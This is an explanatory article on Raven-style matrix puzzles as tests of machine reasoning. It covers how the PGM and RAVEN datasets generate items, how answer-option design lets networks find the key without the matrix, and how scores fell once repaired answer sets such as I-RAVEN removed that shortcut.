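# Raven-style matrix puzzles as tests of machine reasoning, and items with more than one defensible answer

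## What a matrix item is and why machines are given it

A Raven-style matrix item is a picture puzzle. It shows a grid of figures, usually three rows of three, with the bottom-right cell empty, and the solver has to choose which of several candidate figures completes the grid. The format goes back to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test that the psychologist John C. Raven introduced in 1936. AI researchers have written programs for such puzzles since the 1960s, because solving them seems to take abstract reasoning and very little knowledge of the world.

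A program's score is the share of items on which it picks the answer the test-maker counted as right. The score therefore depends not only on how well the program reasons but also on which answer choices the test-maker offered and which one they counted as right.

### The parts of an item

An *item* is one complete puzzle, made up of a grid and a set of candidate answers. The panels shown in the grid form the *context matrix*, and the candidates form the *answer set*. Raven's tests offer eight candidates with a 3×3 grid and six with the smaller formats (Yang and Kunda, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, 2023). The candidate that the test-maker scores as correct is the *key*, and the others are *distractors*.

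The figures have *attributes*, such as shape, size, colour, number and position. A *rule* is a pattern that one attribute follows across a row or down a column. Attributes that vary without following any rule are called *irrelevant attributes*, and Raven's harder items often contain them.

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, give an easy example. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, with lines through them. The lines are dark in one panel of each row, striped in another and clear in the third. They run vertically in the first row, horizontally in the second and obliquely in the third. The last row lacks a square and dark lines, and its lines are oblique, so the missing panel must be a square with dark, oblique lines. Only one of the eight options has all three features, but three show a square, so a solver who notices only the shapes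 can guess among those three and be right a third of the time.

### Where the test came from

Raven designed the test while working with Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, on the hereditary and environmental causes of intellectual disability. The study involved testing parents, and children of all ages, in homes, schools and workplaces. Existing test batteries took hours, some of the people could not read, and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so the new items had to be wordless and nearly self-explanatory. The first standard edition followed in 1938, with 60 items in five sets of rising difficulty. A later edition for more able adults, the Advanced Progressive Matrices, has 36 items in its main set.

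The instructions are deliberately minimal. According to Yang and Kunda, the administrator tells the test-taker that only one option completes the pattern and points it out for a practice item, but never explains why it is correct. The test measures the ability to work out what the pattern is and what would count as completing it.

Raven had studied with Charles Spearman. Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general ability, *g*. Raven aimed his matrices at one component of *g*, the ability to make sense of a confusing situation. Psychologists now mostly say the test measures *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on learned knowledge. That term comes from a different theory, Raymond Cattell's, but many authors treat the two as synonyms.

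The evidence for this reading is largely correlational. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a map on which psychologists placed ability tests by how strongly people's scores on them correlate. Raven's test sits at the centre, among other complex reasoning tests, while simpler verbal, numerical and spatial tests lie towards the edge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a rival view, the Berlin model of intelligence, in which a consistent measure of fluid intelligence needs verbal and numerical tasks as well as figural ones.

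### The rules inside the items

Carpenter and colleagues went through the Advanced test and found that five types of rule could describe almost all of its items:

- **Constant in a row.** An attribute keeps one value along a row and changes from row to row.
- **Quantitative pairwise progression.** An attribute rises or falls by a step between neighbouring panels, as when a row shows one, two and then three black squares.
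- **Figure addition or subtraction.** Laying the first panel's figure over or beside the second panel's, or taking one away from the other, produces the third.
- **Distribution of three values.** Each row contains the same three values, one per panel, like the diamond, triangle and square above.
- **Distribution of two values.** A feature appears in two panels of the row and is absent from the third.

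Most of the difficulty comes from combining rules. Twelve students solved 34 of the items while a camera tracked their eyes. Their error rate was 6% on items with a single progression, 29% on items with a single distribution of three values, and 66% on items with three such distributions. The number of rules in an item, not counting constants, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between items. The eye movements and spoken comments showed that students found one rule at a time, so each additional rule gave them more to remember about what they had explained and what was left. Some items also made it hard to see which figures belonged together. For example, a solver who matches rectangles with rectangles may find no pattern, because the rule applies to all the horizontal figures.

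### One item, worked through

Many language models take only text, so researchers have turned the pictures into numbers. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how Webb and colleagues did it: they replaced each figure with codes for its type, size and colour and left the relations between panels as they were. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, print an item of this kind as a sample prompt. Every panel is a triple of numbers: the top-left one, for example, is (3,5,5). In the table below, each cell lists one of the three numbers for the panels of a row, from left to right, with a question mark for the missing panel:

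| | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3, 6, 4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 3, 6 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Row 3 | 6, 4, ? | 1, 1, ? | 7, 7, ? |

Each panel holds one figure, and the three numbers code its shape, size and colour. The prompt does not label the numbers, and the solution does not depend on which attribute each one codes. An attribute can follow one of four rules. It can stay constant along the row. It can go up or down by 1 or 2 at each step. Its third value can be the sum or the difference of the first two. Finally, the row can contain the same three values as the other rows, each moved one place along.

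The first numbers in the panels follow a distribution of three values, meaning each row contains the same three numbers. Row 1 has 3, 6, 4. These are not constant, their steps of +3 and −2 do not form a progression, and 4 is neither the sum nor the difference of 3 and 6. Row 2 confirms the distribution because it has the same set in the order 4, 3, 6, with every value moved one place to the right and the last one wrapped around to the front. Row 3 already has 6 and 4, so the missing number is 3.

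The other two numbers are easier because each stays constant along a row. The second number is 5 in row 1, 3 in row 2 and 1 in both visible panels of row 3, so the missing value is 1. The third number is 5 in row 1, 1 in row 2 and 7 in row 3, so the missing value is 7. The missing panel is therefore (3,1,7), which appears in the answer set with seven distractors.

A solver who reads down the columns of the matrix reaches the same answer by a slightly different rule. In every column, the second number runs 5, 3, 1, which looks like a progression in steps of −2 and also gives 1. Carpenter and colleagues noticed the same ambiguity in Raven's items, where an arrow that points to twelve, four and eight o'clock along a row could be described as three distributed values or as a rotation by 120 degrees. Such double descriptions are harmless as long as they lead to the same panel. A *rival rule* is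 one that the test-maker did not intend, that also fits every panel shown, and that leads to a different answer.

Camposampiero and colleagues point out that translating an item into numbers takes perfect perception for granted. Somebody has already decided what the figures are and which of their attributes matter, whereas a solver given the drawn item has to work that out.

### Why AI researchers took it up

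Matrix items are appealing partly because a wrong answer is hard to blame on missing knowledge. A solver needs no vocabulary or facts, only familiar shapes and simple relations between them. This argument is stronger for people than for language models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* raises the possibility that a test that leaves out language to be fair to humans is unfair to systems that have learned mainly from text.

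Scoring is also easy, because a computer can check the chosen option against the answer key and no judge has to read an explanation. Random guessing among *n* options gives an expected score of 1/*n*, the *chance level*, which is 12.5% for the usual eight.

Matrix items can also be generated in the large numbers that training requires. Raven's tests contain only about a hundred different items, far too few to train a neural network, as Małkiński and Mańdziuk explain in *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022). But a program can draw rules and attribute values at random and render the result, which is how large collections such as PGM and RAVEN were made. In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) describe a further advantage, which is that a researcher who controls the generator can leave some kinds of item out of training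 and use them for testing. This matters because even people can spoil an intelligence test by practising for it and learning tricks that work only on that test, and neural networks are far better than people at memorising and at exploiting surface regularities. For example, a researcher can train a network on rows in which the number of shapes increases and then test it on rows in which the colour gets darker. If it succeeds, it has probably learned something about increase in general.

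Finally, researchers have decades of human results on the test. Carpenter and colleagues could compare their students' error rates with those of 2,256 British adults, including air force recruits and trainee teachers. But those norms apply only to Raven's own items, and a newly generated item has none until it has been tested on people.

Researchers still use the format. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of analogies between real-world concepts, describes Raven's matrices as a canonical test of analogical reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes 140 matrix items as images and another 200 as text.

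The first solvers did not learn from examples. Thomas Evans wrote a program for geometric analogies in 1964, and Earl Hunt described two algorithms for Raven's items in 1974. Carpenter and colleagues built two programs as models of human solvers. FAIRAVEN solved 23 of 34 items, the same as the median student, and BETTERAVEN, which could handle more abstract rules and keep better track of its goals, solved all but two. Both worked out the missing panel first and then looked for it among the options. A later system by Lovett and colleagues, which Mitchell describes in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), solved 56 of the 60 items in the Standard test. People helped all three programs with perception. They hand-coded descriptions of the panels for FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN, and divided the drawings into objects for Lovett's system. The programmers also supplied the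 kinds of rule or change to look for. Programs therefore scored well on Raven's own items before deep learning, without having to interpret the drawings unaided.

### Two assumptions behind the score

Reading a matrix score as a measure of reasoning means assuming, among other things, that the answer options alone don't reveal which one is correct. A solver that sees the eight options without the context matrix should then score no better than chance, or 12.5%. Barrett and colleagues trained a network on the options alone to check this, because they knew that strong models can find statistical regularities in them. This check is called the *context-blind test*.

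The other assumption is that exactly one option is right. Małkiński and Mańdziuk require this of a valid item, and add that the smallest sufficient set of rules should justify the answer. But the instructions never define what makes a panel fit, and Barrett and colleagues concede that one could in principle justify any of the candidates. For generated items, they define an answer as correct if it is consistent with the process that produced the matrix. A solver, however, sees only the panels, not the process. An option is a *defensible answer* if it completes the matrix under some rule that fits all the panels shown, and an item with more than one such option is an *ambiguous item*. The generator's record identifies the key, but showing that no distractor is also defensible takes a separate check.

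## Generating the matrix

A program that generates matrix items determines which rules can occur in them, how many occur at once, and what else varies in the panels. Many of the matrix items that researchers use to train and test neural networks come from two such programs, PGM and RAVEN.

### From a procedure to a program

*Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (Yang, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) traces item-writing by fixed procedure back to 1986, when Hornke and Habon had university students compose items by making a series of choices from short lists. The students picked a rule, a direction (along the rows or down the columns) and a way of fitting several rules into one drawing. They produced 648 items with one or two rules each. When people solved these items, the three choices explained roughly 40% of the difficulty.

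In 2015 Wang and Su wrote the rules as logical formulas, so that a computer could search for panels that satisfy them. Roughly, such a formula is satisfied when, for some attribute α, the same relation P holds among the three panels in every row. P can derive each panel from the one before it, as a progression does, combine the first two panels into the third, or require the three panels to share out a set of values. People found the resulting items about as hard as Raven's Advanced test, but the program could not produce every kind of item in that test because some of the transformations were hard to code.

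### How PGM builds an item

Barrett and colleagues borrowed heavily from Wang and Su for their Procedurally Generated Matrices, or PGM. Their program starts from an abstract plan and draws the panels last.

The plan consists of one to four *triples*, each made up of a relation (meaning a rule), a kind of object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means that the shade of the shapes increases steadily along the rows or columns. The five relations are progression, *consistent union* (another name for the distribution of three values) and the logical operations OR, AND and XOR. With OR, the third panel contains whatever appears in either of the first two. With AND, it contains only what appears in both, and with XOR, only what appears in exactly one of them.

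The objects are either shapes, which occupy places in a 3×3 grid inside the panel, or lines, which run across the whole panel. Five relations, two kinds of object and five attributes would make 50 triples, but the program allows only 29. Some combinations make no sense, such as a progression on line type, since vertical and diagonal lines have no natural order. The program also never combines rules on number and position in one item, because adding shapes changes which places they fill.

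Next, the program chooses values that obey the plan. It can choose from ten shades, ten sizes, seven types of shape and six types of line, and a panel can hold up to nine shapes. According to Yang and colleagues, it also chooses for each triple whether the rule runs along rows or down columns. One plan can therefore produce many different items.

If the plan does not mention an attribute, the program can keep it constant, for instance by making all the shapes the same size. It can also let the attribute vary at random, provided that the random values do not create another meaningful relation. This safeguard covers only relations that somebody thought of, so unintended rules can still appear. Finally, the program turns the finished description into images of 80×80 pixels.

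One of Barrett and colleagues' sample items has the plan [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type]. The three panels in a row might contain two, three and four shapes. The first panel might also have a vertical line behind its shapes, the second a vertical and a horizontal line, and the third only a horizontal line. The sizes, shades and types of the shapes may vary at random, and the solver has to work out that they don't matter.

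### How RAVEN builds an item

In 2019 Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *RAVEN*, argued that PGM was very large but not very diverse, and that a network might fit its narrow range of items without learning to reason. Their own dataset has 70,000 items, against 1.42 million for each version of PGM, and divides them equally among seven layouts. A panel can show:

- a single figure in the centre
- a 2×2 grid of figures
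- a 3×3 grid of figures
- two figures side by side
- two figures one above the other
- one figure inside another
- a 2×2 grid inside a larger figure

The program represents a panel as a tree of choices. The panel has one or two components, such as the left and right halves. Each component has an arrangement, which determines the number and position of its figures, and each figure has a shape, a size and a colour. The program picks the rules first and removes the branches that could not satisfy them. Then it picks starting values, applies the rules to make a row, and repeats this until it has three rows.

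*A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) lists five shapes, six sizes and ten shades of grey. The rules are the four from the worked item in the previous section: constant, progression, arithmetic and distribution of three values ("distribute three").

Zhang and colleagues based this list on the five rule types that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's test. They dropped the distribution of two values as a separate type because it amounts to a distribution of three in which one value is "nothing". Yang and colleagues point out that the arithmetic rule is broader than Carpenter's, which was about laying figures over one another, because RAVEN's program can also add up quantities.

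In RAVEN, every attribute follows exactly one rule, and all the figures in a component share the same rules. Each component has four rules, one for number or position and one each for shape, size and colour. The three layouts with a single component have four rules per item, and the four layouts with two components have eight. This gives the average of 6.29 rules per item that Zhang and colleagues report, compared with 1.37 for PGM. But the comparison favours RAVEN because it counts "constant" as a rule. PGM has no such relation, so an attribute that never changes adds nothing to its count. In RAVEN's layout with one centred figure, the number and position cannot change, but the item still has a rule for them.

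RAVEN also allows some noise. Figures can be rotated by any of eight angles, and no rule applies to the rotation. In the grid layouts, figures within a panel can look different. For example, if the rule governs the number of figures, they can differ in shape, size and shade and sit anywhere in the grid.

Zhang and colleagues checked their items with a simple solver that received an exact description of every panel and the list of possible rules. The solver chose the option that satisfied the most rules and got every item right. They took this as evidence that only one option satisfies all the constraints. This is good evidence as far as the four rules go, but a distractor could still fit under some other rule.

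### What the generators leave out

| | PGM | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | 3: shapes, lines, or shapes over lines | 7 |
| Rules | Progression, AND, OR, XOR, consistent union | Constant, progression, arithmetic, distribute three |
| Direction of the rules | Rows or columns | Rows only |
| Attributes with a rule | One to four | All but rotation and uniformity |
| Other attributes | Fixed or random | Random, within limits |

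PGM gives a researcher better control over what the solver has to ignore, because the same plan can be used with or without random variation. RAVEN offers more ways of arranging the figures and stores a full description of every panel. But the arrangements in both datasets are hand-coded. Yang and colleagues note that RAVEN's grammar could have generated new layouts, which would have made the items more varied and harder, but its makers fixed the seven layouts in advance.

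Their broader complaint is that generated items are far less varied than items written by people. Both programs mostly combine independent puzzles. The left half of a RAVEN panel is unrelated to the right half, and PGM's lines are unrelated to its shapes. A human writer can make one part depend on another. IMak, a generator designed for testing people, also does this in some items, where a dot moves along the corners of a line that itself changes. A human writer can also mislead the solver about which figures belong together, as in Raven's items where similar-looking figures follow different rules.

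This lack of variety affects what a high score means, because someone who knows the generator can build its rules into the solver, as Hersche and colleagues openly did. Their system uses a trained network to recognise the figures, but its versions of the four rules are fixed in advance, and during training it also receives the correct rule for every attribute. It scored 87.7% on RAVEN and 68.3% on PGM. A person taking Raven's test is not given the rules, so a solver that already has them skips part of the task.

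Comparisons with people are difficult for other reasons too. In informal trials of a few items, Barrett and colleagues found that people with a lot of practice at such tests could score above 80%. Newcomers did much worse and, as Yang and colleagues read the result, often failed almost all the items. Barrett and colleagues decided that a human baseline would be misleading, since their networks had trained on more than a million items. Zhang and colleagues did measure a human baseline on RAVEN, where college students averaged 84.4%. However, the students had first practised on items with only one changing attribute, and the test used only items that were easy to see.

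### The effect of irrelevant attributes

When Barrett and colleagues published PGM in 2018, their best network was one they had designed for the purpose, the Wild Relation Network or WReN. It puts each option in the empty cell in turn and gives the completed matrix a score:

*score* = *f*( Σ *g*(*y*, *z*) )

Here *y* and *z* are numerical summaries of two panels, and the sum runs over all pairs among the nine. The function *g* compares two panels, and *f* turns the total into a single score. The network learns both functions from examples and picks the option with the highest score.

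WReN got 62.6% of the test items right when the irrelevant attributes varied at random and 78.3% when they stayed fixed. Both cases used the same kinds of rules, so the difference of almost 16 percentage points comes from having to find the attributes that matter. Wang and Su's items also became much harder for people once irrelevant attributes varied.

The other networks did worse than WReN on the items with random variation. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 42.0%, and a simpler network scored 33.0%. Even these scores overstate how well the networks solved the matrices, because a network that saw only the answer options reached 22.4%, well above the 12.5% expected by chance.

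WReN's score also depended heavily on which attribute the rule applied to. On items with a single rule, it scored 80.1% when the rule applied to the number of shapes and 26.4% when it applied to their size. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network could not detect small differences in size. If so, many of its errors were perceptual, and a solver given the same items as numbers would not have made them.

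More rules usually made an item harder, but not always. WReN scored 68.5% on items with one triple, 51.1% with two, 44.5% with three and 48.4% with four. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the score rose slightly at four because an item with more rules also contains more evidence for the right answer. A solver that misses one rule may still find the right answer using the others.

### Testing on items unlike those in training

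A network that does well on new items may have learned to solve only items that closely resemble those it was trained on. Barrett and colleagues therefore made eight versions of PGM, called *splits*, which differ in how the training items relate to the test items. In the neutral split, both come from the same range of plans and values. In the other seven, the test items contain something that the training items lack.

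The table gives WReN's results. The validation score is for new items of the same kind as the training items, and the test score is for items that contain what was missing from the training set.

| Split | Missing from training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | Every second shade and size | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes | 46.7% | 27.2% |
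| Triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Triples | 7 of 29 triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Line type | All rules on the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Shape colour | All rules on the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Extrapolation | Upper half of the shades and sizes | 69.3% | 17.2% |

WReN did fairly well with shades and sizes that lay between those it had seen in training, and it had some success with new combinations of familiar triples. It did little better than chance when it had to apply a familiar relation to an attribute that had never followed a rule in training. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who can apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes.

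WReN scored 62.6% on the neutral split but only 17.2% on extrapolation. Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing scores across splits, however, because the test items in one split may be harder than those in another. For example, every extrapolation item has a rule on colour or size, and WReN did especially poorly on size even in the neutral split.

It is safer to compare validation and test scores within a split. For extrapolation, the score still falls 52 points, from 69.3% to 17.2%. Even this comparison is imperfect for the shape-colour split, where every test item has a rule on the colour of shapes and no validation item does, so part of the gap could reflect how hard such rules are to see.

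The cause of WReN's failure in extrapolation is also somewhat uncertain. The items have the same abstract structure as those in the interpolation split, where WReN did much better. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may not properly perceive shades and sizes outside its training range. If so, the low score is weak evidence about whether it had learned the idea of a progression.

They also trained WReN to name the relations, objects and attributes in each item while choosing an answer. This raised its score on the neutral split to 76.9%, and on new pairs of attributes from 27.2% to 51.7%. On extrapolation, its score fell from 17.2% to 15.5%. Learning to name the rules seems to have helped the network combine familiar attributes in new ways, but not handle values absent from its training data.

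### Bringing such splits to RAVEN

RAVEN came without splits of this kind, but Zhang and colleagues tested transfer between layouts. Their best network, trained on items with one centred figure, scored 51.9% on other items of that type and between 35.5% and 40.0% on the three layouts with two single figures. These scores are hard to interpret because RAVEN's original answer options reveal which one is correct. The test also changes only how the panels look, not the rules or attributes.

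In *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2025), Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested whether networks can apply familiar rules to different attributes. They modified I-RAVEN, a version of RAVEN with repaired answer options, so that an attribute follows different rules in training and in testing. In their A/Colour split, for example, colour stays constant along each row during training, but in the test items it follows a progression, an arithmetic rule or a distribution of three. The network has seen all these rules in training, but only on other attributes.

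A-I-RAVEN has ten such splits. Four hold back the changing rules for one attribute: colour, size, shape, or position together with number. Three do the same for a pair of attributes. In the last three, colour follows a single changing rule, such as progression, in training and any of the other rules in the test.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 networks on each split. SCL, which had the best average, scored 83.4% on ordinary I-RAVEN. When shape had always been constant in training, it scored 95.9% on validation items and 49.5% on test items. When both colour and shape had been constant, it scored 96.4% on validation items and 32.0% on test items, and no other network scored higher on those test items.

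Difficulty also explains part of these gaps. The validation items are easier than ordinary I-RAVEN items because one attribute never changes, which is probably why SCL did so much better on them. The test items are harder than ordinary ones because the same attribute always changes. By contrast, SCL's 76.7% on the position split overstates how well it generalises, because in four of the seven layouts the figures cannot move or change in number, so the test items contain nothing new. Accuracy was close to perfect in those layouts and lower in the grids.

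The study also shows how much a score can depend on how a network is trained. Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained all 13 networks with one standard procedure, without tuning it to each network or adding altered copies of the training items. Trained this way, CPCNet scored 70.4% on I-RAVEN, although its designers had reported 98.5%, and PrAE scored 19.5%, down from a reported 77.0%. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two published solvers may therefore be due more to training than to reasoning.

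Their other dataset, I-RAVEN-Mesh, lays one to 12 lines over the figures in the panels. The lines run along the edges of a 2×2 grid, and either their number or their position follows one of the four rules. The dataset tests whether a network that has already learned I-RAVEN can learn the addition from a few examples. The network DRNet scored 26.1% after training on 1/64 of the new items, or about 650. When it had trained on I-RAVEN first, it scored 76.7% with the same number of new items. But training on I-RAVEN first lowered the score of another network, MRNet, from 51.1% to 39.0%.

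I-RAVEN-Mesh makes RAVEN more varied by laying lines over the figures. The lines follow their own rule, independent of the figures, so each new item still combines separate puzzles, which is not the kind of variety that Yang and colleagues asked for.

### Solvers in 2026

Since 2018, networks have improved greatly on PGM's neutral split but much less on its harder splits. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) cite earlier work in which models with nearly perfect scores on familiar kinds of item drop almost to chance on extrapolation and on held-out attributes. These results are for networks trained on PGM, not for general-purpose language models.

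Many recent solvers try to fix this by separating perception from reasoning. Eren and colleagues' system first divides a picture into objects. It then applies the same comparison to every pair of objects and passes only the results to the part that reasons. A rule learned from relations between objects, rather than from the objects themselves, is meant to carry over to shapes the system has never seen.

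There is some evidence that it does. In one of their tasks, the top row shows three objects, the second row shows two of them, and the solver has to find the third. This is the simplest form of a distribution of three values. The system trained on only five of 100 objects and scored 84.4% on the others. An earlier system with a similar division of labour, OCRA, scored 86.4%, and ResNet-50 scored 50.1%.

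Eren and colleagues also built a set of 3×3 matrices in which the training shapes are simple geometric figures and the test shapes include stars and card suits. Each panel contains one object, and rules can run along rows, columns or diagonals. An attribute without its own rule stays constant along the rule's direction. The design cleanly tests whether a rule transfers to new shapes, but it leaves out the random variation that made PGM so much harder for WReN, so a solver can do well without learning to tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones.

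## Writing the wrong options

A distractor has to look something like the key. If the matrix contains only squares and only one of the eight options shows a square, a solver can find the answer without working out the rule. Test-makers therefore often produce distractors by altering the key. But if every distractor is a slightly altered copy of the key, the key resembles the other options more closely than they resemble one another, and a solver can pick it out without looking at the matrix. Benny, Pekar and Wolf describe this conflict in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning* and show that RAVEN's original answer sets have this second flaw.

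### Three ways to alter the key

Yang and colleagues compare three versions of RAVEN's answer sets by drawing each one as a graph. Each option is a point, and a line joins two options if they differ in a single attribute. The three versions share the same matrices and keys and differ only in their distractors.

The original RAVEN program makes seven copies of the key and changes one attribute in each. The graph is a star with the key at the centre. Two distractors can also be neighbours if the program gave the same attribute two different new values, but only the key is a neighbour of all seven other options. Yang and colleagues see this design as an advantage because every distractor is wrong in only one attribute, so a solver who overlooks a rule may find several options that seem to fit.

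Hu and colleagues published a repaired version, Impartial-RAVEN or I-RAVEN, in 2021. Their program chooses three attributes and one new value for each, then builds the answer set as an *attribute bisection tree*. It starts with the key and adds a copy in which the first attribute has its new value. It then copies both panels, changing the second attribute in the copies, and copies all four, changing the third. The resulting eight options contain every combination of the old and new values. Linking the options that differ in only one attribute forms a cube, with one option at each corner. Every option has three neighbours, so the key's position is no different from any other.

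Benny and colleagues produced another repair, RAVEN-FAIR, at about the same time. Their program also starts with the key, but at each step it picks an existing option at random, changes one attribute and adds the result to the set. A distractor can therefore be a modified copy of another distractor, and the graph is a tree whose shape varies from item to item. In one of their examples, the key has two neighbours and two distractors have three. The program discards any new panel that completes the matrix correctly.

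### One item with two answer sets

The item worked through earlier has the answer (3,1,7). Here are two possible answer sets for it, one of each main design:

- Star set: (3,1,7), (4,1,7), (6,1,7), (5,1,7), (3,2,7), (3,4,7), (3,1,5), (3,1,6)
- Balanced set: (3,1,7), (7,1,7), (3,2,7), (7,2,7), (3,1,5), (7,1,5), (3,2,5), (7,2,5)

In the star set, the first number is 3 in five of the options, and no other first number appears more than once. The second number is 1 in six options, and the third is 7 in six options. A solver can therefore find the key, (3,1,7), without seeing the matrix by taking the most common value in each place.

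The same trick fails on the balanced set. The first number is 3 or 7, the second is 1 or 2, and the third is 7 or 5, with each value appearing in four of the eight options. The same set could have been built from any of the eight.

Even when the resemblances between options are balanced, the set can still contain weaker clues to the right answer. For example, if the missing number is the sum of two others, it will tend to be large, so the larger of the two values offered is more likely to be right.

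A drawback of the balanced set is that it gives more credit for partial knowledge. Suppose a solver notices that the second and third numbers stay constant along each row but can't find the rule for the first number. This is a likely way to fail, since constants are the easiest rules. In the star set, four options end in 1 and 7, so a guess among them is right 25% of the time. In the balanced set, only two options do, so a guess is right 50% of the time.

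The table shows how many options remain in each case and how often a guess among them would be right. Both figures apply to a solver that doesn't also look for the most common values.

| What the solver knows | Star set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 (12.5%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| First number | 5 (20%) | 4 (25%) |
| Second or third number | 6 (16.7%) | 4 (25%) |
| First number and one other | 3 (33.3%) | 2 (50%) |
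| Second and third numbers | 4 (25%) | 2 (50%) |
| All three | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

The exact numbers for a star set depend on how the program spreads its changes across the attributes. But with seven distractors and three attributes, at least one attribute must account for three or more of the distractors, so a solver who misses that attribute has at least four options left. In the balanced set, a solver who misses any one attribute has two left.

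A solver that makes an outright mistake also does better on the balanced set. Suppose it makes an error in the first number and works out (5,1,7). The star set contains that panel, so the solver picks it and gets the item wrong. In the balanced set, the closest options are (3,1,7) and (7,1,7), and if the solver picks between them at random, it has an even chance of being scored correct.

A balanced set also tests fewer rules, because its options differ in only three attributes. In an item with eight rules, at least five therefore don't affect the choice, and the solver can tell from the options which ones to ignore. A star set can vary up to seven attributes, one for each distractor.

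Offering more values per attribute reduces the credit for partial knowledge. According to Yang and colleagues, IMak, the generator for human tests, does this in single-rule items by combining four values of the attribute that follows the rule with two values of another attribute. Each attribute's values still appear equally often, but a solver who has settled only the second attribute has four options left instead of two. This works because only two attributes vary, whereas giving three attributes four values each would take 64 options.

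### What solvers can do without the matrix

Barrett and colleagues ran a context-blind test on PGM, in which a network saw only the answer options, and it scored 22.4%. RAVEN was published without such a test. When Benny and colleagues ran one on RAVEN, their network scored 80.17%.

Yang and colleagues report context-blind scores on RAVEN from just over 70% to more than 90%, depending on the network. They also note that the same network could do better without the matrices than with them. Once a network has found the shortcut, the eight matrix pictures mostly add irrelevant information.

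*Learning Abstract Visual Reasoning via Task Decomposition* (Kwiatkowski and Krawiec, 2024) shows how easy the shortcut can be in a real RAVEN item. Seven of the eight options contain a square, and seven contain a large figure. Four share one colour, and no other colour appears more than once. The correct answer is the large square in the most common colour.

The two repairs brought context-blind scores below 20%. Benny and colleagues report 17.24% on RAVEN-FAIR, and 18.64% in their own test on PGM. The PGM figure is lower than Barrett and colleagues' 22.4%, so the result depends on the network and its training. A high score proves that the options contain clues to the answer, but a score near chance only shows that one network failed to find any.

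Benny and colleagues accept scores slightly above chance, arguing that distractors with nothing in common with the key would be too easy to reject. Yang and colleagues agree and leave the threshold to the researcher's judgement. But the balanced set weakens this argument, because its distractors closely resemble the key and the pattern of resemblance still doesn't reveal which option is the key.

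Yang and colleagues also argue that RAVEN-FAIR still leaks information about the key when a solver sees many items. In a single item, the key may have many neighbours in the tree of options or only one, so the tree is a poor guide to which option is correct. Over many items, though, the key tends to have more neighbours than the distractors because it was in the tree from the start. A solver that learns this can improve its guesses by choosing the option with the most neighbours.

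A short calculation shows the size of the effect. The program always makes the first distractor from the key. It makes the second from the key with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, down to 1/7 for the last. On average, the number of distractors that come directly from the key is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 ≈ 2.6

The tree has seven links, each with two ends, so there are 14 ends. The key has 2.6 of these on average, which leaves 11.4 for the seven distractors, or about 1.6 each. The key therefore has about one more link than the average distractor. This clue is less reliable than it could be, because the first distractor has as many links as the key on average, and because two options can differ in one attribute by accident.

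A network trained on tens of thousands of items has ample opportunity to learn this pattern. The network in Benny and colleagues' test scored 17.24%, which suggests that it gained little from the pattern, but a better learner might gain more. I-RAVEN's cube has no such pattern, so a solver can't learn one from any number of items.

The options can also give away the answer in tests written by people. White and Zammarelli found in 1981 that many of Raven's own items could be solved just by studying how the options vary, according to *Error patterns on the Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices Test* (Kunda, Soulières and colleagues, 2016).

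### How the repair changed scores

The best networks on RAVEN turned out to owe much of their success to its answer sets. Xu, Vaidya and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Visual Reasoning*, list scores for several solvers on both RAVEN and I-RAVEN:

| Solver | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| DCNet | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| CoPINet | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| LEN | 72.9% | 41.4% |
| PrAE | 65.0% | 77.0% |
| NCD | 37.0% | 48.2% |
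| Xu and colleagues' system | 92.9% | 93.2% |

On RAVEN, CoPINet and DCNet both beat college students' average of 84.4%. On I-RAVEN, which has the same matrices and the same right answers, they solved fewer than half the items. CoPINet's design helps explain the drop. The network processes all eight options together and subtracts what they have in common to bring out the differences. In a star set, the features the options have in common are those of the right answer. When Benny and colleagues removed this step, so that the network had to judge each option alone, its score on RAVEN fell to 18.4%.

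Shi, Li and Xue (2023), in *Abstracting Concept-Changing Rules for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrix Problems*, ran a stricter comparison by training solvers on RAVEN and testing them on I-RAVEN without further training. CoPINet fell from 95.6% to 15.2% and LEN from 72.4% to 15.0%, both close to chance. These networks had apparently learned almost nothing from the matrices, but that doesn't mean they were incapable of it. Training does little to make a network learn the rules if it can succeed by comparing options. When Benny and colleagues trained CoPINet on RAVEN-FAIR, where this shortcut was largely gone, it reached 50.6%.

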